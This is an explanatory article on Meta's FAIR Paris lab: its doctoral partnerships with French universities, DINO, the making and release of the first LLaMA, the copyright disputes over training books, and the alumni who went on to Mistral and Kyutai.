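# Meta's FAIR lab in Paris and its role in French AI

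## The Paris lab and its ties to French universities

FAIR is the AI research organisation of Meta, the American company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Facebook founded it in 2013 as Facebook AI Research, and Meta later renamed it Fundamental AI Research. The company hired Yann LeCun to run it. LeCun was a French professor at New York University and a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data). In June 2015 FAIR opened a lab in Paris, its first outside the United States. The lab has since trained doctoral students jointly with French universities and had a place in French AI policy. Its researchers have worked on the first LLaMA language models, and some have left to found organisations such as Mistral AI. How much the lab has contributed to AI in France is harder to establish, partly because Google announced a research centre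 in Paris in 2018 and Meta helped pay for the most detailed study of the lab's alumni.

FAIR made its name with open research, which means publishing papers, and usually code, for anyone to use. For example, it released FAISS, a software library that searches a large collection of items represented as lists of numbers for those closest to a given one. According to Asterès' *Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers* (2025), the alumni study that Meta supported financially, 180 outsiders have contributed code to FAISS, and the database company Zilliz built its product on it. Open research doesn't necessarily include open weights. A trained model's weights are its millions or billions of numerical parameters, and a developer who releases them for download lets other people run and adapt the model, under a licence that may be permissive or restrictive. A lab can publish a paper without releasing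 the weights, or release the weights but withhold the training data, which can prevent outsiders from reproducing them.

### The opening in 2015

Facebook announced the Paris lab on 2 June 2015. It was FAIR's third site, after Menlo Park and New York. FAIR as a whole still had only 40 members, according to Vanian's *Facebook to expand artificial intelligence team to Paris* (2015). Florent Perronnin, who had spent many years at the Xerox Research Centre Europe, led the new team. AFP's *Facebook opens new artificial intelligence lab in Paris* (2015) reported that the team had six researchers and that Facebook planned to more than double that number by the end of the year. Gènéthique's *Artificial intelligence* (2015), drawing on the French broadcaster BFM, reported five researchers, with about ten still to be hired.

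LeCun explained the choice of Paris in an interview that FOSSASIA (2015) reposted, saying the company wanted "to take advantage of the pool of talent in Europe". Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, gave AFP the same reason, and AFP added that the company had first considered Britain. Paris did have ties to leading researchers. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another leading figure in deep learning, both came from the Paris area, and VentureBeat noted that Léon Bottou, Gabriel Synnaeve and Nicolas Usunier, all by then at FAIR, had done academic work there. Gènéthique reported that Facebook had also considered the French research tax credit, which the company's own announcement did not mention.

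In that announcement, Facebook (2015) described long-term work on images, language, speech and computing infrastructure, and said it hoped to improve News Feed, photos and search as a result. It also disclosed a collaborative agreement with Inria, France's public research institute for computing, which would open joint study opportunities to doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and established staff. The partnership later produced Cap'FALC, a tool that helps people rewrite documents in language that readers with intellectual disabilities can follow. FAIR and Inria developed it with Unapei, a French disability organisation, and Facebook presented it at the lab's sixth anniversary in 2021.

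### The expansion of 2018

In January 2018, Facebook promised to increase the number of researchers at the lab from 30 to 60. It made the promise at a Versailles summit where President Emmanuel Macron received the heads of 140 international companies. The company would also spend a further 10 million euros by 2022. Meyer (2018) reported in *Facebook Is Making Big Investments in Europe in a Continent-Wide Charm Offensive* that this money would raise the number of funded doctoral places from 10 to 40 and provide servers and data to French public institutions. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the plans included ten latest-generation servers for research institutes, a fund for collecting open data, and a stronger partnership with Inria.

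Spread evenly over five years, 10 million euros is 2 million a year, a substantial sum for doctoral students but very little for a company of Facebook's size. Campus France's *Choose France* described the investment as three times the lab's current budget. Meyer thought the research investments could largely be taken at face value, but added that they also gave Facebook useful lobbying points while European regulators were pursuing it over hate speech, privacy and tax.

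The most detailed later count, from Asterès in spring 2025, is a running total of 123 people since 2015, of whom 59 joined as researchers or engineers and 64 as doctoral students. A chart in the same study adds up to 124 with a slightly different split, so the figures may be slightly off. Of the doctoral students, 42 had defended their theses and 22 were still at work. The lab was therefore at a little over half its target in 2025 if Facebook meant 40 students at any one time, but had passed it if Facebook meant 40 over several years.

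The number of researchers has to be estimated. Fifty of the 59 were still at Meta, as were 16 of the former doctoral students, which makes 66 people. About 6% of them worked outside France, leaving roughly 62 in France, at FAIR or on other Meta teams. The lab could therefore have had 60 researchers in 2025 only if almost nobody had moved to another part of the company. These figures don't show whether it met its target in 2022, since staff numbers could have risen and fallen in between, but 60 looks more like an upper limit than a lower one. Meta was still hiring for the lab in June 2026, after the company's 2025 cuts, when its *Postdoctoral Researcher (PhD)* (2026) advertised a post at FAIR in Paris.

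### How a shared doctorate works

More than half of the people in the Asterès count joined as doctoral students through CIFRE, a scheme France created in 1981. An employer hires a doctoral student, a public laboratory co-supervises the thesis, and the state subsidizes the employer. This kind of arrangement is common in France but less so elsewhere.

Doctoral students at FAIR Paris apply to Meta after a master's degree, and Meta employs them on three-year fixed-term contracts. They also enrol for a doctorate with an academic partner. Meta's recruitment notice, *AI Research Assistant (PhD)*, mentions the universities PSL and Sorbonne as possible partners, along with Inria and the CNRS, the national research centre for all sciences. Students work both at FAIR and at the partner laboratory, supervised by FAIR research scientists and the laboratory's academics. A doctoral school approves each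 student's training plan, monitors progress and takes charge of the defence, according to *Doctoral level*, a page from Sorbonne University's AI centre, SCAI. The university awards the degree. When the contract ends, the student may stay at Meta or leave.

Meta writes in the job advertisement that it expects the doctoral work to be "open science and open source", both on its own side and the partner's. This expectation is weaker than a contractual right to publish, but having an employer that wants the work published matters a good deal to a doctoral student in a field that relies on conference papers.

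Employers receive the public subsidy through the ANRT, the national association for research and technology. Meta's *FAIR Paris* lists both the ANRT and the research ministry among the lab's partners. The subsidy has thus made Meta's doctoral students cheaper to employ, but neither Meta nor Asterès discloses the total saving.

The number of FAIR doctorates that went through CIFRE is also somewhat uncertain. Asterès describes all 64 doctoral students as holders of CIFRE contracts, but it collected its data from public LinkedIn and ResearchGate profiles and checked the names with current FAIR staff. It did not consult the national register of theses or the ANRT's files. The CIFRE label is based on the lab's standard practice, and the lab's own page from about 2020 did offer doctoral posts on those terms, so the label is probably right for nearly all of the students.

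### Mathilde Caron and DINO

Mathilde Caron wrote her thesis under this arrangement. In May 2021 she was in the third year of a doctorate at Inria and FAIR, according to the programme of a seminar at KTH (2021), the Swedish technical university. Julien Mairal of Inria supervised her with Piotr Bojanowski and Armand Joulin of FAIR. All three co-wrote papers with her, including *Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2019). Université Grenoble Alpes awarded her degree. Adrien Bardes had a similar arrangement in Paris a little later. Bardes names LeCun as the adviser at Meta and Jean Ponce as the one at Inria and the École Normale Supérieure (*Adrien Bardes*).

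Caron worked on self-supervised learning, which trains a network on images without labels. The usual method at the time needed people to label each picture ("dog", "bicycle"). In *Self-supervised learning of deep visual representations*, Caron (2023) describes this annotation as costly, sometimes impossible, and often ambiguous, so that the annotators' choices influence the system. Her first approach was deep clustering, in which the network sorts pictures into groups that look alike and learns from the groups as it goes. This scaled badly and was prone to trivial solutions, in which the network satisfies the training objective without learning anything about the images.

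DINO, which Caron and colleagues at FAIR and Inria published in 2021, avoids this by using two copies of the same network, a student and a teacher. The program cuts several large and small crops out of one photograph. The teacher receives only the large crops, the student receives all of them, and training adjusts the student until its output for a small crop matches the teacher's output for a large one. The student therefore has to infer what the whole picture contains from a small part of it, such as a patch of fur. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's and are not trained directly. The two networks could match trivially by giving the same answer to every picture. DINO prevents this with two corrections to the teacher's output, one that stops any single answer from dominating and one that stops the output from spreading evenly across all possible answers.

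The trained network's patterns of attention (the parts of the image on which it draws most heavily) traced the outlines of objects, although no one had ever shown it an outline. This side effect was the result that drew notice. Caron concludes in her thesis that the networks hold explicit information on which parts of an image belong together, that their general-purpose features carry over well to other tasks and datasets, and that her methods beat their supervised counterparts on several benchmarks. She also trained networks on hundreds of millions of images taken at random from the internet. Few university groups could have run experiments of that size in 2021, so computing power seems to have been the company's main contribution, though that is an inference. The thesis was runner-up for the 2022 Gilles Kahn prize of the French computing society.

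This line of research continued after she finished. DINOv2 followed in 2023, and by the end of March 2025 people had downloaded it more than 9 million times, according to Asterès. DINOv3 came out in August 2025 and tackles a problem with very long training runs, in which a network's description of the whole image keeps improving while its description of each small region gets worse. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) introduces a remedy called Gram anchoring and reports that a single model, without further tuning, outperforms specialised systems across a broad range of vision tasks. Meta released the models, and Inria is still among the paper's affiliations ten years after the first agreement.

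### PRAIRIE and its jury

FAIR had ties to individual laboratories through doctoral students, and Facebook had ties to a state-funded institute, PRAIRIE (the Paris Artificial Intelligence Research Institute). PRAIRIE came out of a competition that the Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), the public agency that funds research projects, ran for the government under the 2018 national AI strategy.

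ANR's call for bids, *Instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle* (2018), limited the national programme's share of an institute's budget to a third and required at least a third from public partners and at least a third from companies. Bidders needed company commitments worth 20% when they applied, with a target of 33% after three years. Companies could become partners but could not receive any of the grant. ANR's *Précisions sur l'appel à manifestations d'intérêt 3IA* (2018) specified that they could contribute in cash or in kind, provided that auditors could trace the value.

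The CNRS, Inria, the Institut Pasteur, Université de Paris and PSL founded the PRAIRIE institute. At its inauguration in October 2019, it had 36 research chairs and sixteen company partners, including Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, the carmaker PSA and the drug company Pfizer. Université de Paris' *Inauguration de PRAIRIE* (2019) named the sixteen but did not state what any of them paid, so Facebook's share of the funding remains unknown, though being one of sixteen partners does not suggest a dominant role.

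The makeup of the jury that assessed the bids was awkward, because a juror from Facebook could have been judging, among other things, what Facebook had offered. ANR's *Jury* (2018) lists thirteen scientists, chaired by Aude Billard of the Swiss technical university EPFL. Three of them were affiliated with a technology company as well as a university: Joëlle Pineau (McGill and Facebook), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford and Google) and Kate Crawford (New York University and Microsoft). Institut Pasteur's *Paris-based "PRAIRIE" project selected as an Interdisciplinary Institute of Artificial Intelligence (3IA)* shows that all three companies were partners of PRAIRIE by the time its founders announced that it had won. Partners' commitments were among the criteria on which the jury marked the bids.

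The call required everyone involved in the evaluation to follow the agency's ethics code, particularly its provisions on conflicts of interest. ANR's *Charte de déontologie et d'intégrité scientifique* (2018) says a conflict exists when a person's ties could, by their nature and intensity, call that person's impartiality or independence into question. Evaluators must declare present and past ties when they take up the role, and must prevent a conflict or end it at once. Concealing a conflict counts as serious misconduct. The jury list gives affiliations but no declarations, so it does not show whether Pineau, Li or Crawford declared an interest or sat out the discussion of PRAIRIE.

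The overlap is documented, but there is no record that it affected the outcome. The jury ranked the bids, a steering committee of state representatives then made a proposal, and the prime minister decided. Twelve consortia applied and four survived the first round in November 2018, according to Inria (2019). All four became institutes in April 2019, with at least 75 million euros of state money between them, according to the French government's *Lancement de 4 Instituts Interdisciplinaires d'Intelligence Artificielle (3IA)* (2019). PRAIRIE and Toulouse both received an A+ in the first round, according to ANR's *Liste des projets proposés pour la seconde phase* (2018). Any jury would have found it hard to leave out a Paris bid backed by Inria, the CNRS and PSL.

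### The loss of academics to companies

Critics have long complained that company labs rely on public research and then hire away its researchers. A researcher who leaves a university for a company stops teaching and takes on fewer doctoral students or none, which also harms the training of the next generation. French ministers shared at least the concern about training. When the government announced the four institutes, Cédric O, the secretary of state for digital affairs, said France had to keep and attract the best researchers so that they would train future ones.

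There is little evidence for or against the complaint. AFP reported in 2015 that FAIR Paris's first recruits were to come from France's leading public and private institutions, which fits the complaint, but Perronnin came from Xerox. Assessing it properly would require knowing how many of the lab's researchers had left a public post. The Asterès study does not provide that figure because it recorded where people went after FAIR, not where they had been before.

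Defenders of the lab answer that the alternative to a Meta job in Paris was often a job in California, and that shared posts kept people close to French laboratories. There is some support for this in the careers of LeCun and Bengio, who had both established themselves in North America long before FAIR had a Paris office. Asterès found that 93% of the lab's people, excluding current doctoral students, were still working in France. Even among those who had left Meta, only about one in ten had gone abroad. But the study doesn't compare them with other French AI researchers of the same age and standing, so nobody can tell how many of the 93% stayed in France because of the lab.

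The lab's defenders have a weaker case on keeping researchers in French public research than on keeping them in France. By 2025, 35 people had left Meta after working as a researcher or completing a doctorate at FAIR Paris, and three of them worked in French public research. Even if all three had been doctoral students, that would be 3 out of 42 finished theses, all of which had an academic supervisor. Some of the others might never have wanted a university career. A shared doctorate does give the public laboratory three years of a student's work and a share in the papers, but the student has rarely stayed in public research afterwards.

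## How Paris researchers built the first LLaMA

Hugo Touvron and Guillaume Lample both did their doctorates partly at Meta. In February 2023 they were first and last author on the paper that introduced LLaMA, a family of language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text and write by repeating that prediction. One of LLaMA's smaller versions outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger, though LLaMA was not the strongest model of its day. Within days of the release, anyone could find the weights online.

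### The fourteen authors

LeCun wrote on X in November 2025 that about a dozen people at FAIR Paris had made the first LLaMA, according to Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025). Thomas Scialom, who led work on Llama 2 at Meta, told the podcast Latent Space that "my friends from Paris office" had created it. It is less clear which of the LLaMA paper's 14 authors worked in Paris. Business Insider's *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent* named the three authors still at Meta in May 2025 and used LinkedIn to trace the 11 who had left, but gave no work locations.

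Four authors have the best-documented ties to both Meta and a French university or school. Lample wrote a CIFRE thesis with UPMC, now part of Sorbonne University, according to ActuIA's *Guillaume Lample*. Touvron defended a thesis at Sorbonne University on computer vision rather than language, according to the university's *ISIS-GRETSI-EEA 2023 thesis prize* (2023). *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) lists Meta, Inria and the École Normale Supérieure among Gautier Izacard's affiliations. *Tensor Decompositions for Temporal Knowledge Base Completion* (Lacroix, Obozinski and Usunier, 2020) lists both FAIR and the École des Ponts, just outside Paris, for Timothée Lacroix.

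Another seven probably worked in Paris. ML Anthology's *Lacroix, Timothée* lists a 2022 paper on theorem proving that Marie-Anne Lachaux, Aurélien Rodriguez, Thibaut Lavril and Xavier Martinet wrote with Lample and Lacroix. Baptiste Rozière had worked with Lachaux and Lample on translating programming languages in 2020. Armand Joulin had supervised Caron's thesis jointly with Inria, and Edouard Grave later joined Kyutai, a Paris lab. None of this proves where they worked in 2022, since co-authors often work in different cities. There is no comparable evidence for Naman Goyal, Eric Hambro or Faisal Azhar. Eleven people in Paris would fit LeCun's "about a dozen".

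### How the project began

The project seems to have grown out of mathematics. Lample said in a 2023 talk that the team had been trying to solve mathematical problems with language models, according to a listener's notes, *Notes on "Mistral 7B's secrets" talk by Lample* (rootavish, 2023). OpenAI's Codex was available only through an API (a paid connection to a model on the owner's servers), which the team found limiting. The account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the theorem-proving paper that six of the LLaMA authors had just written.

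One team at Meta had already built OPT, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and another had built Galactica, a model for scientific text that Meta took offline after three days in November 2022. The LLaMA authors thank Susan Zhang and Stephen Roller, who had worked on OPT, for help with removing duplicate text. But a September 2023 news report quoted by Slashdot described a fight over computing resources with another Meta research team, whose rival model the company eventually abandoned. According to the report, the fight left many of the LLaMA researchers bitter, and more than half of the authors had left Meta by then.

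Insiders also blamed LeCun. *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?* summarises anonymous complaints that language-model researchers struggled to get processors and engineers because LeCun was unenthusiastic about the technology. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that LeCun warned Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the company should match OpenAI. Both accounts could be right, because that warning came after ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

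By then the Paris team had a nearly finished model called Genesis and wanted to release it openly. Meta's legal and policy staff resisted, according to five people who spoke to the newspaper. They reminded Zuckerberg of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Meta's platforms, and Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned that openness could attract regulators. Zuckerberg wanted to release something quickly and, after a meeting in late January 2023, sided with the researchers. Genesis became LLaMA, short for "Large Language Model Meta AI".

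### Small models and a lot of text

Anyone training a language model on a fixed computing budget has to divide it between a larger model and more training text. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) tested this trade-off on more than 400 models and found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind used this ratio to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, and it outperformed much larger models.

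*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule gives the best model for a given training budget. The rule ignores the cost of using the model. A developer pays for training once, but every token the model writes adds a computing cost that depends on the number of parameters. The Paris team therefore trained its small models on far more text than the rule advised. Scialom calls following the rule the "Chinchilla trap", and thinks the LLaMA team could have reported better scores for the same amount of computing but preferred to make something people could use.

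Two approximations from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) are enough to estimate the saving. To produce a token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations, so each training token takes about six operations per parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA was trained on a trillion tokens.

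- Training LLaMA-13B: 6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 7.8 × 10²² operations
- Training GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations
- Producing one token: about 26 billion operations for LLaMA-13B and 350 billion for GPT-3

LLaMA-13B needed about a quarter as much computation as GPT-3 to train and about a thirteenth as much per token to run. Under the 20-to-1 rule for tokens to parameters, the same amount of training computation would have produced a model with about 25 billion parameters, trained on about 510 billion tokens. That model would probably have scored somewhat better, but it would have needed nearly twice as much computation to run.

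The table compares the four LLaMA models with GPT-3 and Chinchilla. A GPU-hour is one hour on one Nvidia A100 chip. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | GPU-hours | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 | 82,432 | 35.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 77 | 135,168 | 46.9 |
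| LLaMA-33B | 33 billion | 1.4 trillion | 42 | 530,432 | 57.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 | 1,022,362 | 63.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | – | 43.9 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | – | 67.5 |

Only the smaller models were trained on far more data than Chinchilla's rule recommended for their size. LLaMA-65B closely followed Chinchilla's recipe, and its training took about three weeks on 2,048 chips. *LLaMA* (2023) estimates that the four final training runs used 777 megawatt-hours of electricity, out of 2,638 for the whole project. Most of the computing therefore went to other work, presumably experiments and failed runs.

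### Data and design

The team trained LLaMA only on publicly available data. About four-fifths came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and the rest from code on GitHub, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Lample put Wikipedia's 20 largest language editions at 27 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of what the team needed. The researchers removed duplicates and low-quality text from the web pages and kept only those in English, so the model learned very little French.

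LLaMA is a transformer, the standard design for language models, in which each layer draws on earlier tokens to refine its representation of the current one. The team made three changes to the original design, all of which other groups had already used:

- It rescaled the numbers entering each part of a layer, instead of those leaving it, which makes training more stable.
- It replaced ReLU, a simple function that sets negative values to zero, with SwiGLU, which multiplies two transformed copies of the input so that one controls how much of the other gets through.
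- It used rotary embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its representation, so that a comparison of two tokens reflects the distance between them.

The harder work was the engineering. Lample described faulty chips that silently corrupted calculations and sudden spikes in the model's error that could ruin a training run. The team also rewrote by hand the code that calculates parameter adjustments, because moving data between chips took so much time.

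### The results in 2023

LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most of the benchmarks in the paper. On MMLU it led by only three points, and Lample warned in the 2023 talk that noise of even one to five points matters when comparing models like these. The comparison also favored LLaMA a little, since GPT-3 was nearly three years old. Still, matching GPT-3 with a thirteenth of the computation per token was an advance for anyone who couldn't afford a large cluster.

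LLaMA-65B was competitive with the best published models overall but trailed them on the MMLU benchmark. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 69.3%, and a brief round of further training on instructions raised LLaMA-65B to 68.9%. The best score the researchers knew of was 77.4%, from an OpenAI model.

The researchers were fairly frank about the model's faults. LLaMA-65B gave truthful answers to 57% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This was twice GPT-3's rate, but they concluded that the model was still likely to make things up. Toxic output tended to increase with model size. On a test of stereotypes, LLaMA-65B was slightly less biased than GPT-3 on average but more biased on religion.

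### Release and leak

Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023 under a licence for non-commercial research, and researchers had to apply for the weights. In a post quoted in AIwire's *Meta Releases LLaMA Foundation Language Models to Researchers* (2023), Zuckerberg presented the release as part of Meta's commitment to an "open model of research". According to The New York Times, the company gave 4,000 outside researchers access and soon had more than 100,000 requests. Within days someone had posted the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

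Developers began adapting LLaMA almost at once. Stanford researchers made Alpaca at modest cost by training LLaMA further to follow instructions, and other projects reused their training data. Scialom recalled that people had complained the Llama models were too big, and that two weeks later one was running on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

Critics objected that nobody can recall weights once they are public. A company that offers its model only through an API can cut off an abusive user or correct a fault for everyone, but a downloaded copy keeps working whatever its licence says. Stanford researchers showed that LLaMA readily produced racist material. In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg, calling Meta's approach risky and comparing it unfavourably with OpenAI's.

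Meta replied that openness would improve the technology faster and spread the company's influence. "The platform that will win will be the open one," LeCun told The New York Times in an interview that the NZ Herald reprinted. This argument is more about competition than safety, and it does not answer the point about recall. *Runaway LLaMA* offered a better defence by arguing that earlier open models such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B had so far done much more good than harm. It also noted that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers kept to Meta's terms. The restricted licence therefore did little for safety after the leak.

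### The dispute over books

One of LLaMA's sources was Books3, a publicly available collection of nearly 200,000 books that had come from a pirate library. Many of the books were in copyright, so being publicly available did not make them lawful to copy. Books were a small part of the training text, but the researchers suggested that LLaMA-65B trailed its rivals on MMLU because it was trained on only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while the rivals had used up to two terabytes of books.

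The comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Richard Kadrey and Christopher Golden sued Meta in California in July 2023, and other authors joined them. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that training on their books was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission, because the authors had not produced enough evidence that the training harmed the market for their work. Chhabria stressed that the decision covered only the 13 plaintiffs and did not make Meta's practice lawful in general. He also left open a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books to others while downloading them.

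In March 2025 the French publishers' association SNE and two authors' organisations, the SGDL and SNAC, brought their own case before the Paris judicial court. They accused Meta of copyright infringement and of parasitism, which in French law means profiting unfairly from someone else's effort and investment. They demanded that Meta remove the datasets it had used without permission.

The American ruling is a poor guide to this case, because France has no general fair-use defence. European Union law allows companies to copy works for automated analysis, but only if they have lawful access and the owner hasn't opted out. The pirated origin of the books could therefore matter more in Paris than in California.

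### Llama 2 and after

Responsibility for the models then left FAIR. LeCun attributes Llama 2, 3 and 4 to GenAI, a product organisation that Meta set up in 2023. The people working on the models changed less abruptly. Scialom said that Llama 2 started from the first LLaMA, and that Touvron and Lample both worked on it, although Lample left Meta early in 2023. Scialom was in Paris when discussing the model on the Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM*.

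Meta's executives argued over whether to release Llama 2 in the summer of 2023, according to Fortune (November 2024). LeCun pushed for release, and Meta published the weights that July under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Meta later trained Llama 3 on far more data than its earlier models, using 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version.

After Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, developers found that the company had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks. LeCun later admitted that "results were fudged a little bit," The Decoder reported. He said Zuckerberg had lost confidence in those involved and sidelined GenAI. That year, executives in Meta's AI division discussed "de-investing" in Llama and using competitors' closed models, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark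 Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*. A spokesperson said Meta remained fully committed to Llama.

By 2026 Meta was releasing the weights of some models and selling access to others only through an API. Its newer Muse models come from another division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In October 2026 Meta launched Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called its "largest and most capable model yet" (Euronews, *Meta launches new 'most capable' AI models*, 2026). Muse Glimmer, released in August, is closer to the first LLaMA. It has 30 billion parameters, runs on a user's own machine and has an open licence, according to *Meta dévoile Muse Glimmer* (Baba Aissa, 2026).

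## Where the lab's researchers went: Mistral, Kyutai and AMI Labs

By May 2025, only three of the 14 LLaMA authors still worked at Meta: Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar. Business Insider found that five had joined Mistral AI, a Paris company whose models compete with Meta's. The other six had each joined a different employer, among them Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic and Kyutai, a non-profit lab in Paris. The 11 who left had spent more than five years at Meta on average, and seven had left by the end of June 2023, about four months after LLaMA's release. The count is more than a year and a half old, so others may have moved since.

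Asterès tracked everyone who had passed through the Paris lab. Of the 30 or so people who had left and whose new employers it identified, nine were at Mistral, six at Google DeepMind's Paris office and three at Kyutai. Others had gone to Apple, Microsoft, the defence company Helsing and the carmaker Stellantis.

We can't tell from these totals whether doctoral students followed their supervisors out of the lab. Some colleagues did end up together again. Baptiste Rozière left Meta in August 2024 for Mistral, where he rejoined Guillaume Lample and Marie-Anne Lachaux, with whom he had worked on translating programming languages. But Gautier Izacard and Edouard Grave, who had worked together on the Atlas paper, ended up at Microsoft and Kyutai, respectively.

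### Mistral's founders

Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023 with Arthur Mensch, who came from Google DeepMind. Mensch had co-written DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, the source of the 20-to-1 rule that the LLaMA team ignored for its smaller models. Some reports wrongly list him as a LLaMA author.

Lample, Lacroix and Mistral's first employee were all doctoral students and then researchers at FAIR Paris, according to Asterès' *Les trajectoires des chercheurs passés par META FAIR* (2025), the French original of the alumni study. Lacroix was already at Meta when the Paris lab opened, though. Business Insider reports that he spent eight years and five months at the company, which puts his start in about January 2015.

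Mistral AI's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* attributes the company's founding to the state of the industry in 2022, when large technology companies were innovating but "were also closing off". This is a slightly odd reason for two founders whose employer, Meta, was about to give thousands of outside researchers the weights of their model. The fight over computing resources inside Meta may have mattered as much.

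### Mistral 7B and LLaMA

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023, less than four months after its first employee started. The accompanying paper has 18 authors, four of whom had also co-written the LLaMA paper. Mistral 7B closely resembles the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. Both are 32-layer transformers with the same three changes to the original transformer design.

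LLaMA-7B and Mistral 7B differ mainly in attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens. To avoid repeating calculations, the model stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for each earlier token. LLaMA-7B has 32 attention heads in each layer, which compare tokens in parallel, and each head has its own keys and values. In Mistral 7B, groups of four heads share them, so each layer stores only eight sets. Mistral 7B also limits attention in each layer to the latest 4,096 tokens. Information from further back can still reach the current token, because lower layers have already passed some of it to tokens within that window.

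The saving in memory is easy to calculate. Each key or value contains 128 numbers, and each number normally takes up two bytes.

- LLaMA-7B: 2 × 32 layers × 32 sets × 128 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 0.52 megabytes per token, or about 1.07 gigabytes at its limit of 2,048 tokens
- Mistral 7B: 2 × 32 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 0.13 megabytes per token, or about 0.54 gigabytes for a full window of 4,096 tokens

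Mistral 7B therefore needs half the memory for twice as much text, and its memory use stops growing once the window is full, which makes it cheaper to run for many users at once. Other groups had invented both techniques, as well as those used in LLaMA.

| | LLaMA-7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Release | February 2023 | September 2023 |
| Parameters | 6.7 billion | 7.3 billion |
| Context length (tokens) | 2,048 | 8,192 |
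| MMLU (%) | 35.1 | 60.1 |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens, sources listed | Undisclosed |
| Licence | Non-commercial research, on application | Apache 2.0 |

Mistral 7B beat LLaMA-33B, which had more than four times as many parameters, on MMLU, though LLaMA-65B scored three points higher. Mistral 7B also beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark in Mistral's paper. The changes to attention probably don't explain these scores, since they were meant mainly to save memory. Better or more training text is a likelier reason, but Mistral did not disclose its training data.

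Mistral released its weights more freely than Meta had. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the model, and Mistral posted a link to download it. But Mistral disclosed less about its methods than Meta had. The LLaMA paper had listed its data sources and their proportions, which gave outsiders a starting point for rebuilding the dataset.

### Mistral in late 2026

Investors put 105 million euros into Mistral in June 2023, before it had released anything, according to its law firm, Orrick (2026). In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, led a 1.7-billion-euro round that valued Mistral at 11.7 billion. A year later Samsung led a 3-billion-euro round at a valuation above 21 billion, Mealha (2026) reported in *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round*. Mistral called the round the largest equity fundraising by a European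 technology company.

Mistral told VentureBeat in spring 2026 that it employed 1,000 people. It has more than 125 business customers and expects its annual recurring revenue (current subscriptions and contracts, projected over a year) to reach 1 billion dollars by the end of 2026, according to Howcroft and Landauro. It is spending 4 billion euros on data centres in France and elsewhere in Europe. Mensch wants the company to rely entirely on its own computing capacity in the long term.

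Mistral's licensing terms vary between models. In 2024 it published the weights of Mistral Large 2 under a licence for research and non-commercial use, and companies had to pay for access through its API (Willison, *Mistral Large 2*). These terms were close to those of the first LLaMA and stricter than Meta's terms for Llama 3.1, released a day earlier.

Mistral AI's licences later became more generous. The company released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, and a smaller model, presented in *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026), under the same licence in March 2026. In April, it released the weights of Mistral Medium 3.5 under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026), the company deprecated that model on 31 October and recommends Mistral Large 4 for new projects.

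Open weights, which FAIR's researchers had justified as good science, are also a selling point for Mistral. Banks, armed forces and public agencies often want to run a model on their own servers, and a company that sells only through an API can't offer them that.

### Kyutai and Nabla

Kyutai stayed closer to FAIR's original model. Its founders announced it in November 2023 as a non-profit lab for open research, with nearly 300 million euros from Xavier Niel's telecoms group Iliad, Rodolphe Saadé's shipping company CMA CGM and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

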